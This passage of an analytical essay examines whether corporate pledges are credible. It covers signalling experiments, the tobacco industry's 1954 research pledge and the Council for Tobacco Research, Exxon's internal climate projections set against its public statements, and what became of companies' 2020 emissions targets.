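People seem to prefer free messages as long as those work. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders in an experiment communicate by cheap talk, by burning money or by both. Senders mostly just talked. Cheap talk tended to break down only when their interests moved further from the receiver's, and then the senders with the best news began to burn money to back up their words.

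Receivers don't always respond as the theory predicts. In three experiments in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, Quek (2016) gave some senders a strong reason to carry out a threat and others a weak one. Senders with a strong reason were more likely to pay an unrecoverable cost when they made the threat, so paying was evidence of their motivation. But receivers were no more likely to give way when a sender had paid, although senders had expected them to be. Free threats worked surprisingly well, with 51% of receivers giving way to one in an online version and 56% in a laboratory at MIT.

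The payment in that study was small, and the size of the cost turned out to matter. In December 2017, Quek tested the four kinds of cost set out in his later paper by asking 1,707 American adults to read about a Country X that threatens war over territory. Each person read about one kind of cost to X, at one level from 0 (costless) to 10 (extremely costly), and rated how likely X was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

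| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. Quek suggests that a small payment may reveal that the sender wouldn't make a larger one. A high cost raised credibility, though for installment costs the gain over a free threat was too small to rule out chance. Even a small cost helped if it was reducible, meaning that the sender recovers it by following through. That is encouraging for deposits, which kept a wavering company to its pledge at little expense in the theory section's worked example.

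The rows are hard to compare, however. All four threats in the first column cost X nothing, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap of 1.34 can only come from wording or chance, and it is larger than the effect of a high sunk cost (0.85). The improvement within the last row is therefore much more reliable evidence than its lead over the other rows.

Politicians read such signals much as the public does. For *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament and found that sinking costs and tying hands both affected how leaders and ordinary citizens judged a country's resolve. But the researchers spelled out the signal in hypothetical scenarios, whereas outsiders judging a company have to work out the signal's cost for themselves.

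These studies also concern threats, whereas a company that pledges to prevent harm is offering restraint, and the difference may be important. In the *Quick on the Draw* survey experiment, Americans took the mobilisation of a small part of a foreign army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not see even a large withdrawal as conciliatory. If people judge companies the same way, a sincere company will have to give up much more to be believed than the theory implies.

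Tying hands also requires an audience that will punish a broken promise. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments to test whether citizens penalise a leader who threatens another country and then backs down. They did, under a wide range of conditions, and more severely the further the leader had escalated. Historical evidence is less supportive. Quek cites Marc Trachtenberg's study of a dozen great-power crises, which found little sign that such penalties were crucial in any of them. Survey respondents give up nothing by telling a pollster they disapprove, and neither do customers who say they would abandon a company that broke its word.

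### What a pledge buys

Announcing a pledge may help a company avoid a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, told voters, environmental activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. The pledges that weakened demand for a law in these experiments were therefore the kind that reveals least about any one company.

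Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, found much less. They ran two randomised studies with over 2,800 people, chosen to resemble the US population, and used real corporate material. In the first, some participants read about Coca-Cola's pledges on plastic waste, and some learned that the company supported, or opposed, a law requiring refundable deposits on bottles. Both statements were true, because Coca-Cola has done each in different places. The pledges improved people's opinion of the company's morality and credibility, but they had no significant effect on support for the law and didn't make Coca-Cola noticeably better at persuading people for or against it.

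The second study dealt with insecticides that harm bees, a less familiar subject on which opinions should shift more easily. Participants who read about Walmart's efforts became more favourable to regulation by about 3 points out of 100. Two opposing reactions seem to explain this small change. These participants thought Walmart was less likely to fight a law, which was associated with more support for one, but they also thought the problem was already being solved, which was associated with less.

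Kim and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiment on an industry-wide pledge. They found no effect in the full sample, and a drop in support for regulation of less than two points among participants who passed a check on how they had taken in the information. So a pledge probably does little to reduce public support for regulating a company, even if it improves the public's opinion of the company. Kim and colleagues caution that their results are weak evidence about companies that lobby regulators directly or negotiate with campaigners. Malhotra and colleagues did include officials and activists and found the effect in both groups, so an industry-wide pledge may reduce support for regulation more among the people who write the rules than among voters.

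## Research funding and internal documents in tobacco and oil

In 1954, cigarette makers promised newspaper readers that they would support research. Lawsuits later forced the companies to publish millions of pages of internal papers, so anyone can now read much of what they were writing to one another at the time. Journalists and historians have gathered a smaller set from the oil company Exxon. Both industries paid for research into the dangers of their own products, which ought to be a sign of good faith, and their files make it possible to check whether it was.

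### The Frank Statement

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest US cigarette companies met Hill & Knowlton, a public relations firm, at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to research linking smoking with lung cancer. John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that supporting science was better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a 2024 review. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced*, a note filed with the archive copy, gives an estimated audience of 43 million Americans.

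Fourteen companies and trade associations signed the advertisement, which Frontline's *A Frank Statement* reproduces in full. It began by saying that scientists did not regard recent experiments on mice as conclusive. The signatories stated that their products were "not injurious to health" and that they "always have and always will cooperate closely" with the people responsible for public health. They also promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", set up a joint Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and put a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" in charge, with a board of outside scientists to advise.

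The pledge was fairly concrete by corporate standards, but the signatories did not promise to publish what the research found, to study any particular question, or to change the product if it proved harmful. Industry spokesmen made such promises informally. George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said in 1954 that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew it was selling something harmful. In 1955 a television interviewer asked Clarence Cook Little, the committee's scientific director, what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that "it would be made public immediately". Both promises depended on a discovery of harm, and the companies kept control over deciding when one had been made.

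### What the Council paid for, and what it avoided

The Tobacco Industry Research Committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. In the committee's early years, Hill & Knowlton ran it from the floor below the firm's own offices in the Empire State Building, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*. A 1953 paper in the firm's files described the task: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

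The best case for the Council comes from Harmon McAllister, its scientific director from 1991, who testified for the companies in a federal lawsuit. In *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he explains that university scientists applied for grants, the advisory board rated the applications, and the scientific director chose among them, following the ratings closely. Between 1954 and 1999 the Council spent about $317 million on research. It gave 1,335 grants to about 1,200 scientists at some 300 institutions, and they published at least 6,400 papers, many in leading journals. Little, an eminent geneticist who had founded the Jackson Laboratory and run what is now the American Cancer Society, had the credentials the companies had promised.

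But the tobacco companies had also chosen the first advisory board, and nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease sat on it. Little testified in a 1960 court case that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. He also refused to sponsor animal experiments, which he thought relevant only to animals, and the committee paid for no studies of disease rates among smokers. These were the obvious ways to find out whether smoking was dangerous. In a 1989 survey of scientists with Council grants, only one in six said their research was related to understanding the link between smoking and health. Most of those surveyed believed smoking caused serious disease.

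The Council eventually paid commercial laboratories to expose mice and hamsters to smoke, from about 1970 to 1981, spending nearly $12 million at one firm. In 1977 Robert Heimann, president of American Tobacco, complained to the Council's chairman that this contract research "bastardizes a fine concept of objectivity", since outside scientists no longer had free rein over the money. The chairman replied that the advisory board reviewed contracts as thoroughly as grants. Accepting Heimann's complaint would have ended the Council's most direct work on smoking, though he may have meant it as a defence of the 1954 pledge.

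McAllister's $317 million excludes separate funding for what the Council called special projects. In its proposed findings for the same lawsuit, the Justice Department (2003) alleged that industry lawyers recommended which projects to approve. The judge later devoted part of the ruling to joint research directed by the companies' "Executives and Lawyers", including the development of witnesses.

### What company scientists wrote privately

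In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that studies of patients "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured industry and outside laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the people he met believed that smoking caused lung cancer. In 1962 Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds chemist, called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence for them "scant". He added that his department had kept much of its data unpublished "because they are concerned with carcinogenic or co-carcinogenic compounds or patentable material". Seven years earlier, Little had promised on television to announce findings about carcinogens.

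In public the companies admitted nothing. "We do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous," the chairman of Philip Morris said on television in 1971.

Some of the papers concern the research programme itself. In 1970 the director of research at Philip Morris wrote of the Council, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation" that smoking causes disease. Two years later Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, summed up nearly twenty years of policy in a memorandum that SourceWatch quotes from the later court ruling. He called the policy "a holding strategy" of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", defending the public's right to smoke, and encouraging scientific research. Outsiders rarely get more direct evidence of the intention behind a pledge.

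The memorandum dates from 1972, and the files are less clear about what the signatories of the January 1954 pledge believed at the time. Edwin Jacobs, an industry lawyer, recalled that many officials then expected the cancer claims to prove false, and some may have sincerely hoped that the committee would clear their product. If so, the pledge failed because nothing in it made the companies act once their own scientists had changed their minds.

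### The 2006 ruling and the 1998 settlement

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law that Congress had written mainly for organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler tried the case without a jury. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, found a scheme to defraud smokers in "most, but not all, of the areas" that the government had alleged. She accepted that scientists had reached no consensus before the US Surgeon General's report of 1964, but found that the companies had begun a joint campaign in the 1950s to deny a link between smoking and disease that their own documents recognised. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her ruling that over 50 years the companies "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public".

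Another judge, Lee Sarokin, had been harsher in 1988, calling the Council "nothing but a hoax created for public relations purposes", according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. The word "hoax" fits the industry's claim that this research was the inquiry it had promised smokers, but not the 6,400 papers, most of which were ordinary biomedical science by people who had no part in any deception.

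The companies avoided the largest penalty the government sought, which was $280 billion in past profits from sales to smokers under 21 between 1971 and 2000, including interest, according to California Healthline's *Appeals Court Rejects Potential $280 Billion Penalty in Federal Lawsuit*. After the appeals court ruled that out, the government sought $130 billion for other remedies, then cut the figure to $14.5 billion. Kessler did not order the companies to give up any profits. They had to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar", publish corrective statements, and keep their litigation documents public for another 15 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc., et al* (2006). The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* does not apply to the Council, the Tobacco Institute or the manufacturer Liggett.

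The companies appealed until 2010, when the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The corrective advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, and a later order kept signs up in about 200,000 shops until June 2025, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. So the public correction began 63 years after the promise. At a discount rate of 8% a year, a penalty payable in 2006 was worth less than two cents on the dollar in 1954, even to somebody certain it would come.

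In November 1998 the largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which had sued to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, but they raised cigarette prices almost at once, so smokers covered much of the bill. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* recounts that the agreement closed the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research, which had funded work on passive smoking, and that the 2006 ruling barred the companies from rebuilding them. Between the settlement and that ruling, Philip Morris started its own External Research Program, which spent about $200 million in eight years. Three of the program's six advisers had ties to the closed Center. Kessler had reason to hold, in a 2004 decision listed in the Justice Department's *Litigation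 Against Tobacco Companies*, that the settlement did not by itself remove the likelihood of new violations.

The settlement and a separate settlement with Minnesota also required the companies to publish the internal papers they had handed over in lawsuits. Historians have probably learned more from this requirement than from any other term of the two agreements.

### Whether the funder's money shapes the findings

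Many scientists who took tobacco money were honest, which raises the question of how much the money mattered. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews of research on passive smoking published between 1980 and 1995. Thirty-nine concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, and authors with tobacco industry ties wrote 29 of them.

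According to *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, a BMJ news report on Barnes and Bero's study, 94% of industry-linked reviews (29 of 31) found no harm. Among the other reviews, the share was 13% (10 of 75). After Barnes and Bero allowed for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review status, only the authors' affiliation still predicted the conclusion. The odds of finding no harm were 88.4 times higher for authors with industry ties. Odds ratios look dramatic when one group nearly always gives the same answer, so comparing 94% with 13% gives a better sense of the size of the gap. The plausible range for the ratio is wide, from 16.4 to 476.5, because only two industry-linked reviews found harm, and moving even one of them would change the figure a great deal.

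The study doesn't show whether money changed anyone's mind, because the industry may have hired people who already doubted the danger. The difference hardly matters to a reader who knows who paid for the review, but three quarters of the articles did not disclose their funding.

In at least one case, a funder's influence on a review is visible. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review of cot death that Philip Morris commissioned. The first draft said that a baby's exposure to smoke after birth was an independent risk. After company executives commented, the published version described the effect of this exposure as less well established. The author had kept the right to publish and final control of the text, the two safeguards that defenders of industry funding usually point to.

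Tobacco companies sometimes decided what a study should find before it began. In 1981 Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers in Japan had up to twice the lung cancer risk of non-smokers' wives. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero document how the companies set out to produce a credible study that would refute his.

### Exxon's forecasts and its public statements

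Exxon's own scientists studied whether its products would warm the planet. From 1979 the company measured carbon dioxide in the sea and air from one of its supertankers, and its researchers built climate models, mostly with university colleagues. In 2015 journalists published memos, dating from 1977 onwards, that warned Exxon's managers about global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked whether the projections in such documents had proved accurate.

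"Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections" draws on 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. It analyzes the 12 that gave both a temperature forecast and the greenhouse gas levels behind it. These were seven internal memos and five published papers, dated 1977 to 2003, and they contained 16 projections. Company scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections and had taken the other four from outside research.

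The simplest test compares each projection's warming per decade with the warming that followed. Supran and colleagues counted a match if the difference could be statistical noise, meaning that its 95% confidence interval included zero. Ten of the 16 projections matched.

That test is unfair to a scientist who understood the climate but misjudged how much fuel people would burn. A second test therefore divides the warming by the rise in "forcing" and multiplies the result by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Forcing is the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre. Suppose a model projected 1.0°C of warming because it assumed that forcing would rise by 2.0, but forcing rose by 1.2 and the world warmed by 0.6°C. The projection was 0.4°C too high, but the model's physics was right, because both sets of figures imply 1.85°C of warming for a doubling.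 Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test.

Some documents contained several projections for different emissions scenarios. If each graph or table counts once, 10 of 12 pass the first test and 9 of 12 the second. The published range of 63–83% covers all these ways of counting.

Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error from assuming no warming at all. If the world warmed by 0.20°C a decade, a projection of 0.25°C would score roughly 75%. On the whole, Exxon's scientists did as well as academic and government scientists of the same era. Exxon's 16 projections averaged 67% on both tests, against 69% for 18 outside projections. On average, Exxon's projections forecast warming of 0.20°C a decade, and the outside projections 0.19°C. Exxon's earliest projection, from 1977, forecast far too much warming, and on the second test it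 did worse than assuming none.

The company's public statements sounded very different.

| Subject | Inside the company or in its scientists' papers | In public |
|---|---|---|
| A coming ice age | A 1977 briefing to top management forecast a "super-interglacial", hotter than any time in at least 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled that in the 1970s "people were concerned about global cooling" |
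| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Eleven documents from 1979–85 gave dates with a median of 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company still cited "scientific uncertainties" about the human role in recent climate change |
| Whether climate models are any use | In 1985 the scientist leading the work called the company's modelling "state of the art" | In 1999 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, spoke of "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
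| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million instead of 450 | A 1982 projection implied 1.3°C more warming | In 2015 Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said "We do not really know" the effects |

An internal Exxon memo from 1988 set out a plan to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". The uncertainty was real, and Exxon's scientists reported a margin of about 21% around their average warming forecast, compared with 16% for academics. But their range never included zero warming.

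### ExxonMobil's reply

ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, responded to the 2023 study by repeating that people who talk about what "Exxon knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". It has long accused critics of picking damning sentences out of tentative papers, and it points out that its scientists were publishing their work openly.

Exxon did not keep this science secret. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and the US Department of Energy printed one of them in 1985. But the science reached a small audience, and Exxon's executives told a larger one that nobody could know what the company's scientists had reported.

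Counting every projection is also a good answer to the charge of selective quotation, because a temperature curve is harder to take out of context than a sentence. But the available internal documents may themselves be a selective sample. They came from ExxonMobil's own website, the news organisation InsideClimate News and a watchdog group's archive, and other papers may exist that would make the company look better or worse.

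Supran and Oreskes's 2017 study also drew an objection because it compared Exxon's internal documents with public communications that came largely from Mobil, a separate company until the merger. The objection applies less to the 2023 study, which relies more on statements from Exxon and the merged company. That study does make a similar small error, describing Raymond as Mobil's chief executive in 1997, when he was running Exxon.

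Two of the three researchers disclose that they had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, and the Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that had sold its Exxon shares in protest, partly funded the study. The passive-smoking reviews are a reason to take these ties seriously. The study's main defence is that the documents and temperature records are public, so anyone who distrusts the scoring can repeat it.

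Exxon's accurate forecasts prove what its scientists knew, but not what its executives believed, because managers can sincerely distrust their own experts. Supran therefore goes too far in calling the study "the nail-in-the-coffin" for ExxonMobil's claim that it was falsely accused (Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*, 2023). The 1988 memo is better evidence of what the executives believed, since its subject was what to tell the public.

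### Money for doubt, universities and algae

Oil companies also paid groups that disputed the science. In 1998, a team at the American Petroleum Institute that included an Exxon lobbyist drafted a plan that defined victory as average citizens coming to "understand" the uncertainties in climate science. ExxonMobil funded the Cato Institute, a think tank that published a report in 2004 suggesting that climate scientists had switched from predicting cooling to predicting warming simply because temperatures had begun to rise.

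In 2008 ExxonMobil promised in its annual citizenship report to stop funding "several" policy groups whose position on climate change could divert attention from the real discussion. It dropped some groups, but the promise had not named any, and until 2018 the company remained a member of the American Legislative Exchange Council, which had given climate sceptics a platform. Outsiders could not tell whether this broke the promise because they did not know which groups it covered.

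Other spending was constructive. In 2002 ExxonMobil pledged up to $100 million to Stanford University's Global Climate and Energy Project, which developed low-emission technology. Stanford's scientists could publish their results, but a disappointing result about a new kind of solar cell would not embarrass an oil company, and a good result would not embarrass it for at least some decades.

The best-known example is Exxon's work on algae fuel. In 2009 the company announced that it would spend up to $600 million on developing the fuel with Synthetic Genomics, a biotechnology company, and it showed the green algae tanks in its advertisements for years. In 2018 it set a target of being technically able to produce 10,000 barrels a day by 2025, about a quarter of 1% of its oil and gas output at the time. It withdrew in early 2023 after spending about $350 million, equal to a little over two days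 of its 2022 earnings.

The algae fuel programme is weak evidence about the company's intentions, and would have been even if it had succeeded. A company with no plan to sell less oil would also have had good reasons to fund it, including the advertising and the chance of owning a valuable fuel. The programme may still have been an honest failure, since $350 million is a lot to spend on a pretence, algae fuel is hard to make cheaply, and other oil companies had given up sooner.

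### Why the research money proved so little

The cigarette makers appeared to be sinking costs by paying for research. This spending could show good faith only if it was more than a company would spend if it planned to keep selling cigarettes whatever the research found.

The tobacco companies spent far too little on research for it to be a costly signal. The Council for Tobacco Research spent $317 million over 45 years, or about $7 million a year for the whole industry. That total is about a tenth of 1% of the $280 billion the government later claimed. The comparison is rough, because the claim included interest and the Council's total isn't adjusted for inflation, but no reasonable correction would make the research look expensive. Readers in 1954 couldn't have made this comparison because the advertisement stated no amount, which was itself a reason for caution.

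The spending also gave the industry time, which a sincere company would not have valued. As long as research continued, the industry could say that the question was open and regulation should wait. A company that privately expected bad news gained more from this delay than one that expected good news, so it should have been willing to pay more for the research, like the aggressive state that pays to calm its rivals while it arms. The industry valued voluntary agreements for similar reasons. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document for a major British tobacco company, which shows that the companies knew their agreements on marketing and pack labels were ineffective. They promoted them to head off mandatory rules and gain access to governments.

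Controlling what scientists studied mattered more to the tobacco industry than controlling what they found. Grantees of the Council for Tobacco Research published thousands of papers, which the industry could tolerate because few of them were about smoking. Freedom to publish is a useful protection only if scientists can also choose to study questions whose answers might ruin the sponsor.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston comes much closer to that. Since 1980 it has received about half its money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and most of the rest from makers of vehicles and engines, and its sponsors do not choose the studies or approve the results. In the 1990s industry groups attacked a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths in six American cities. The institute gave the raw data to an independent team, and in 2000 it published a reanalysis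 that largely confirmed the study and supported the tighter air standards industry had fought. A carmaker determined to deny the harm would have been foolish to fund the institute. The carmakers' motives were mixed, since US law requires them to show that new emission controls are safe, but the arrangement exposed them to bad news in a way the Council never exposed the tobacco companies.

Exxon's climate modelling passes the same test, because its scientists studied a question that could damage the company and published damaging answers. The research was still a poor guide to how the company would behave, since the people who ran it did not decide what Exxon told the public or how much oil it sold.

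### What these files cannot show

The tobacco and Exxon files are the best evidence of the intentions behind corporate promises, but they come from companies that prosecutors, plaintiffs and journalists had already singled out. Suppose that 100 companies promise to study the risks of their products, and 20 of them are insincere. Lawsuits then open the files of ten insincere companies and two sincere ones. A historian who reads all twelve sets will find bad faith in 83% of them, although only 20% of the 100 companies were insincere. Lawyers seldom sue companies whose products turn out to be harmless, and those companies' memos go unstudied.

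The cigarette companies planned their campaign together, so the files of Philip Morris, Reynolds and the others are closer to one independent case than to six.

The published papers may make the tobacco companies look better than they were. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* notes that the companies still withhold some documents as confidential or legally privileged. In 2004 the court fined Philip Morris $2.75 million after finding that eleven of its executives and officers had failed to preserve evidence, according to the Justice Department. A reader can be confident that the tobacco pledge was a bad one without knowing how many other pledges are like it. To estimate that, researchers would need a list of pledges compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out.

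## Emissions targets that have come due

CDP, a non-profit formerly called the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies each year whether they have a target for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, what the target is and how much of it they have achieved. Researchers can therefore start with the companies that reported a target for a given year and find out what became of each target, whether or not anybody sued the company.

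Many companies set emissions targets for 2020, the first deadline year with enough results to study. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies whose targets ended that year.

### What became of the 2020 targets

Jiang and colleagues kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought. Companies have more control over these emissions than over those of their suppliers and customers. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Together the companies emitted 2.5 billion tonnes directly in 2020, about 5% of the world's total.

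Jiang and colleagues counted a target as met if the company reported 100% progress or marked it "achieved", even before 2020. They counted it as missed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and had fallen short, and as disappeared if the company stopped reporting on it before then without having met it. They left out companies that no longer answered CDP's questionnaire, so the companies with disappeared targets were still filling it in.

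| | Met | Missed | Disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 633 (60.8%) | 88 (8.5%) | 320 (30.7%) |
| Companies that issued a press release about the outcome | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Companies whose outcome reached the news | 48 | 3 | 0 |

The 61% probably overstates the companies' success a little. They had 1,541 targets in total, and a company that met one target and let another disappear still counted as a success. The companies also reported their own outcomes, although those that said they had met their targets made larger cuts than those that admitted missing them.

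Many of the disappeared targets had been missed. Where the target was an absolute cut, meaning fewer tonnes in total instead of fewer tonnes per unit of output, Jiang and colleagues could compare it with the emissions that the company reported for 2020. They found that 63.2% of these companies had fallen short, which is 74 of 117 going by the base given in Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability*. Among companies that reported a result, only 12% had fallen short.

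Adding those 74 to the 88 admitted failures raises the share of companies that missed their targets from 8.5% to 16%. Nobody can check the other 203 disappeared targets in the same way. The share would be 35% if all of them failed, and about 28% if they failed at the same rate as the 117. So most companies met their targets, but there were probably two unreported failures for every one reported to CDP.

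The pandemic is a poor explanation for the targets' disappearance, since only 15% of them disappeared in 2020. Companies whose targets disappeared had also been more likely to be behind schedule in earlier years, much as early payments predicted the final result in the Magdeburg climate game. Companies that openly missed their targets gave less warning, since the share of them behind schedule jumped only in 2019, a year before the deadline.

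### Who heard about the failures

Of the 88 companies that missed their targets, Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78. Twenty-six of these reports acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words. The rest left readers to infer the failure or wrote about targets for 2030 and 2050 instead.

Only three of the 88 failures reached the news, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan Activewear. All three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports. If journalists had picked three of the 78 companies at random, all three would have been companies that had admitted failure only about 3% of the time. Journalists seem to have repeated the companies' admissions without checking any targets themselves. The search covered only headlines, so it may have missed articles that mentioned a failure further down.

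*Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, measured share returns from the day before the news to ten days after it. Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8% worse than expected given the market's movements, and FedEx's did 4.2% worse. Kraft Heinz's and FedEx's headlines announced the missed goals. Gildan's headline didn't mention a failure, and its shares did only 0.3% worse. Kraft Heinz and FedEx also received shareholder proposals on environmental matters the following year.

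In these cases, companies were punished for admitting failure but not for staying silent. Two share prices over a fortnight are thin evidence, though, because much else can move a price in that time, and FedEx's shareholder proposal was about climate lobbying. Most companies that admitted failure also drew little attention. InterContinental Hotels Group reported that it had ended the period with a 10.2% increase and missed its target, and the search found no news story about it. Still, an executive deciding what to put in the next report would notice that admitting a failure carried some risk, while omitting it carried no visible risk.

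### What a missed target cost, and what announcing it had brought

Jiang and colleagues looked for penalties by comparing all 88 companies with companies that had met their targets. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when CDP released the results to investors on 11 October 2021, or when companies published their own reports. The tone of environmental news coverage, the scores from two rating services and the number of shareholder proposals did not change significantly either. These results held when the researchers dropped the industries whose revenue had changed most in the pandemic, and when they looked only at high-emission industries.

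The one exception they found was MSCI, one of the rating services, which gave lower environmental scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. The difference was about 5%, according to the 2023 version.

The study covered only 88 failures and one year of results afterwards, so it could have failed to detect small or slow penalties. The share prices are also hard to interpret, because missing a target can save money, which may have pleased some shareholders. Trading volume is a better test because it should rise when investors learn something that matters to them, whether they think the news is good or bad, and it did not rise.

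Companies had benefited from announcing the same targets. News outlets covered the announcements of 89 companies and the outcomes of 51. After companies set targets, the long-term tone of their environmental coverage improved by 1.3% and their scores from the two rating services rose by 2.1% and 3.9%, according to the 2023 version. These gains were small, but they came years before the deadline, and companies that later missed their targets did not measurably lose them.

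Shareholders responded less positively. The 2020 study found no significant share-price response to announcements, but it covered only 90 companies. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (2025), by the same three researchers, examined 2,417 announcements and found that shares fell by an average of 0.235% over five days, relative to the return predicted from the market's movements. The fall was about 0.6 percentage points larger for companies whose emissions figures had passed the stricter grade of outside checking. In the most careful comparison, the companies with the worst share-price reactions later cut their emissions, relative to revenue, by significantly more than those with the best.

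Investors apparently expected credible companies to spend substantial amounts on their targets, and on average they were right. An announcement is therefore a poor signal, because it costs sincere companies more than insincere ones, the opposite of what Spence's condition requires. Outsiders also can't learn much about a single company from how its share price reacts, since prices fell after only 53.5% of announcements.

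### Three in 88 as a chance of being caught

In the theory section's worked example, the careful company keeps its pledge only if the chance of detection is above 0.1. At a detection rate of three in 88, or 0.034, the $40 million penalty has an expected value of only $1.4 million, well below the $4 million cost of keeping the pledge. If companies missed about 290 targets, as the 28% estimate implies, the rate is nearer 0.01.

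These figures are only a rough proxy for the chance of a penalty, since media coverage isn't itself a penalty. Gildan received coverage and hardly suffered. MSCI also marked companies down without relying on press coverage, and a customer or lender could do the same.

In the worked example, the company also can't change its chance of detection. Companies with emissions targets partly control theirs by choosing whether to admit failure. Three of the 26 that admitted failure got into the news, a rate of 0.115, and none of the others did.

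If fear of exposure were the only reason to keep a pledge, hardly any company in the example would keep one at these rates. But 633 real companies reported keeping theirs, so either they had other reasons or keeping the pledge cost them very little.

### Were the targets easy?

Some targets were clearly easy to meet. BMW promised to cut emissions by 20% between 2015 and 2020 and did so by 2017. On average, the companies had promised cuts of about 3% a year, while those that met their targets reported cuts of 5–12% a year from measures such as efficiency and renewable power. Growth in output may have offset part of those cuts. Companies with less to cut also did better. By the study's counts, about 70% of companies in low-emission industries met their targets, compared with 56% in high-emission ones.

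A company can meet an emissions target even if the target didn't affect what it did. Aldy, Toffel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Voluntary Corporate Emission Targets in a Patchwork Policy Landscape* that emissions may fall because a company sells a factory, because its local electricity grid becomes cleaner or because a carbon price makes pollution expensive. Suppose a carbon price will cut a cement maker's emissions by 20% whatever it promises. The company can then announce a 20% target and meet it without the pledge having any effect on its emissions.

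Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it, so easy targets alone don't explain why companies met their targets. *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion* (2016), by Ioannou, Li and Serafeim, also used CDP data and found that companies with harder targets completed a higher percentage of them. The pattern was stronger in high-pollution industries and for projects that needed more novel knowledge.

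A company can complete most of its emissions target and still miss it. One that promises a 10% cut and manages 6% has completed 60% of its target, and one that promises 30% and manages 24% has completed 80%.

The result may mean that ambitious targets make people try harder, as managers often hope. Or companies that already had serious plans may have been the ones willing to announce ambitious targets, in which case a target was a fairly good signal of intent at the time, though it may be a weaker one now. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that first set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance, which would fit with companies noticing that nobody was checking and starting to copy the sincere companies.

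The type of target may be informative too. *Managing Carbon Aspirations* (Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer, 2017) found that companies with targets for absolute reductions significantly cut their emissions. Unlike an intensity target such as Shell's, an absolute target requires a company to cut its total emissions.

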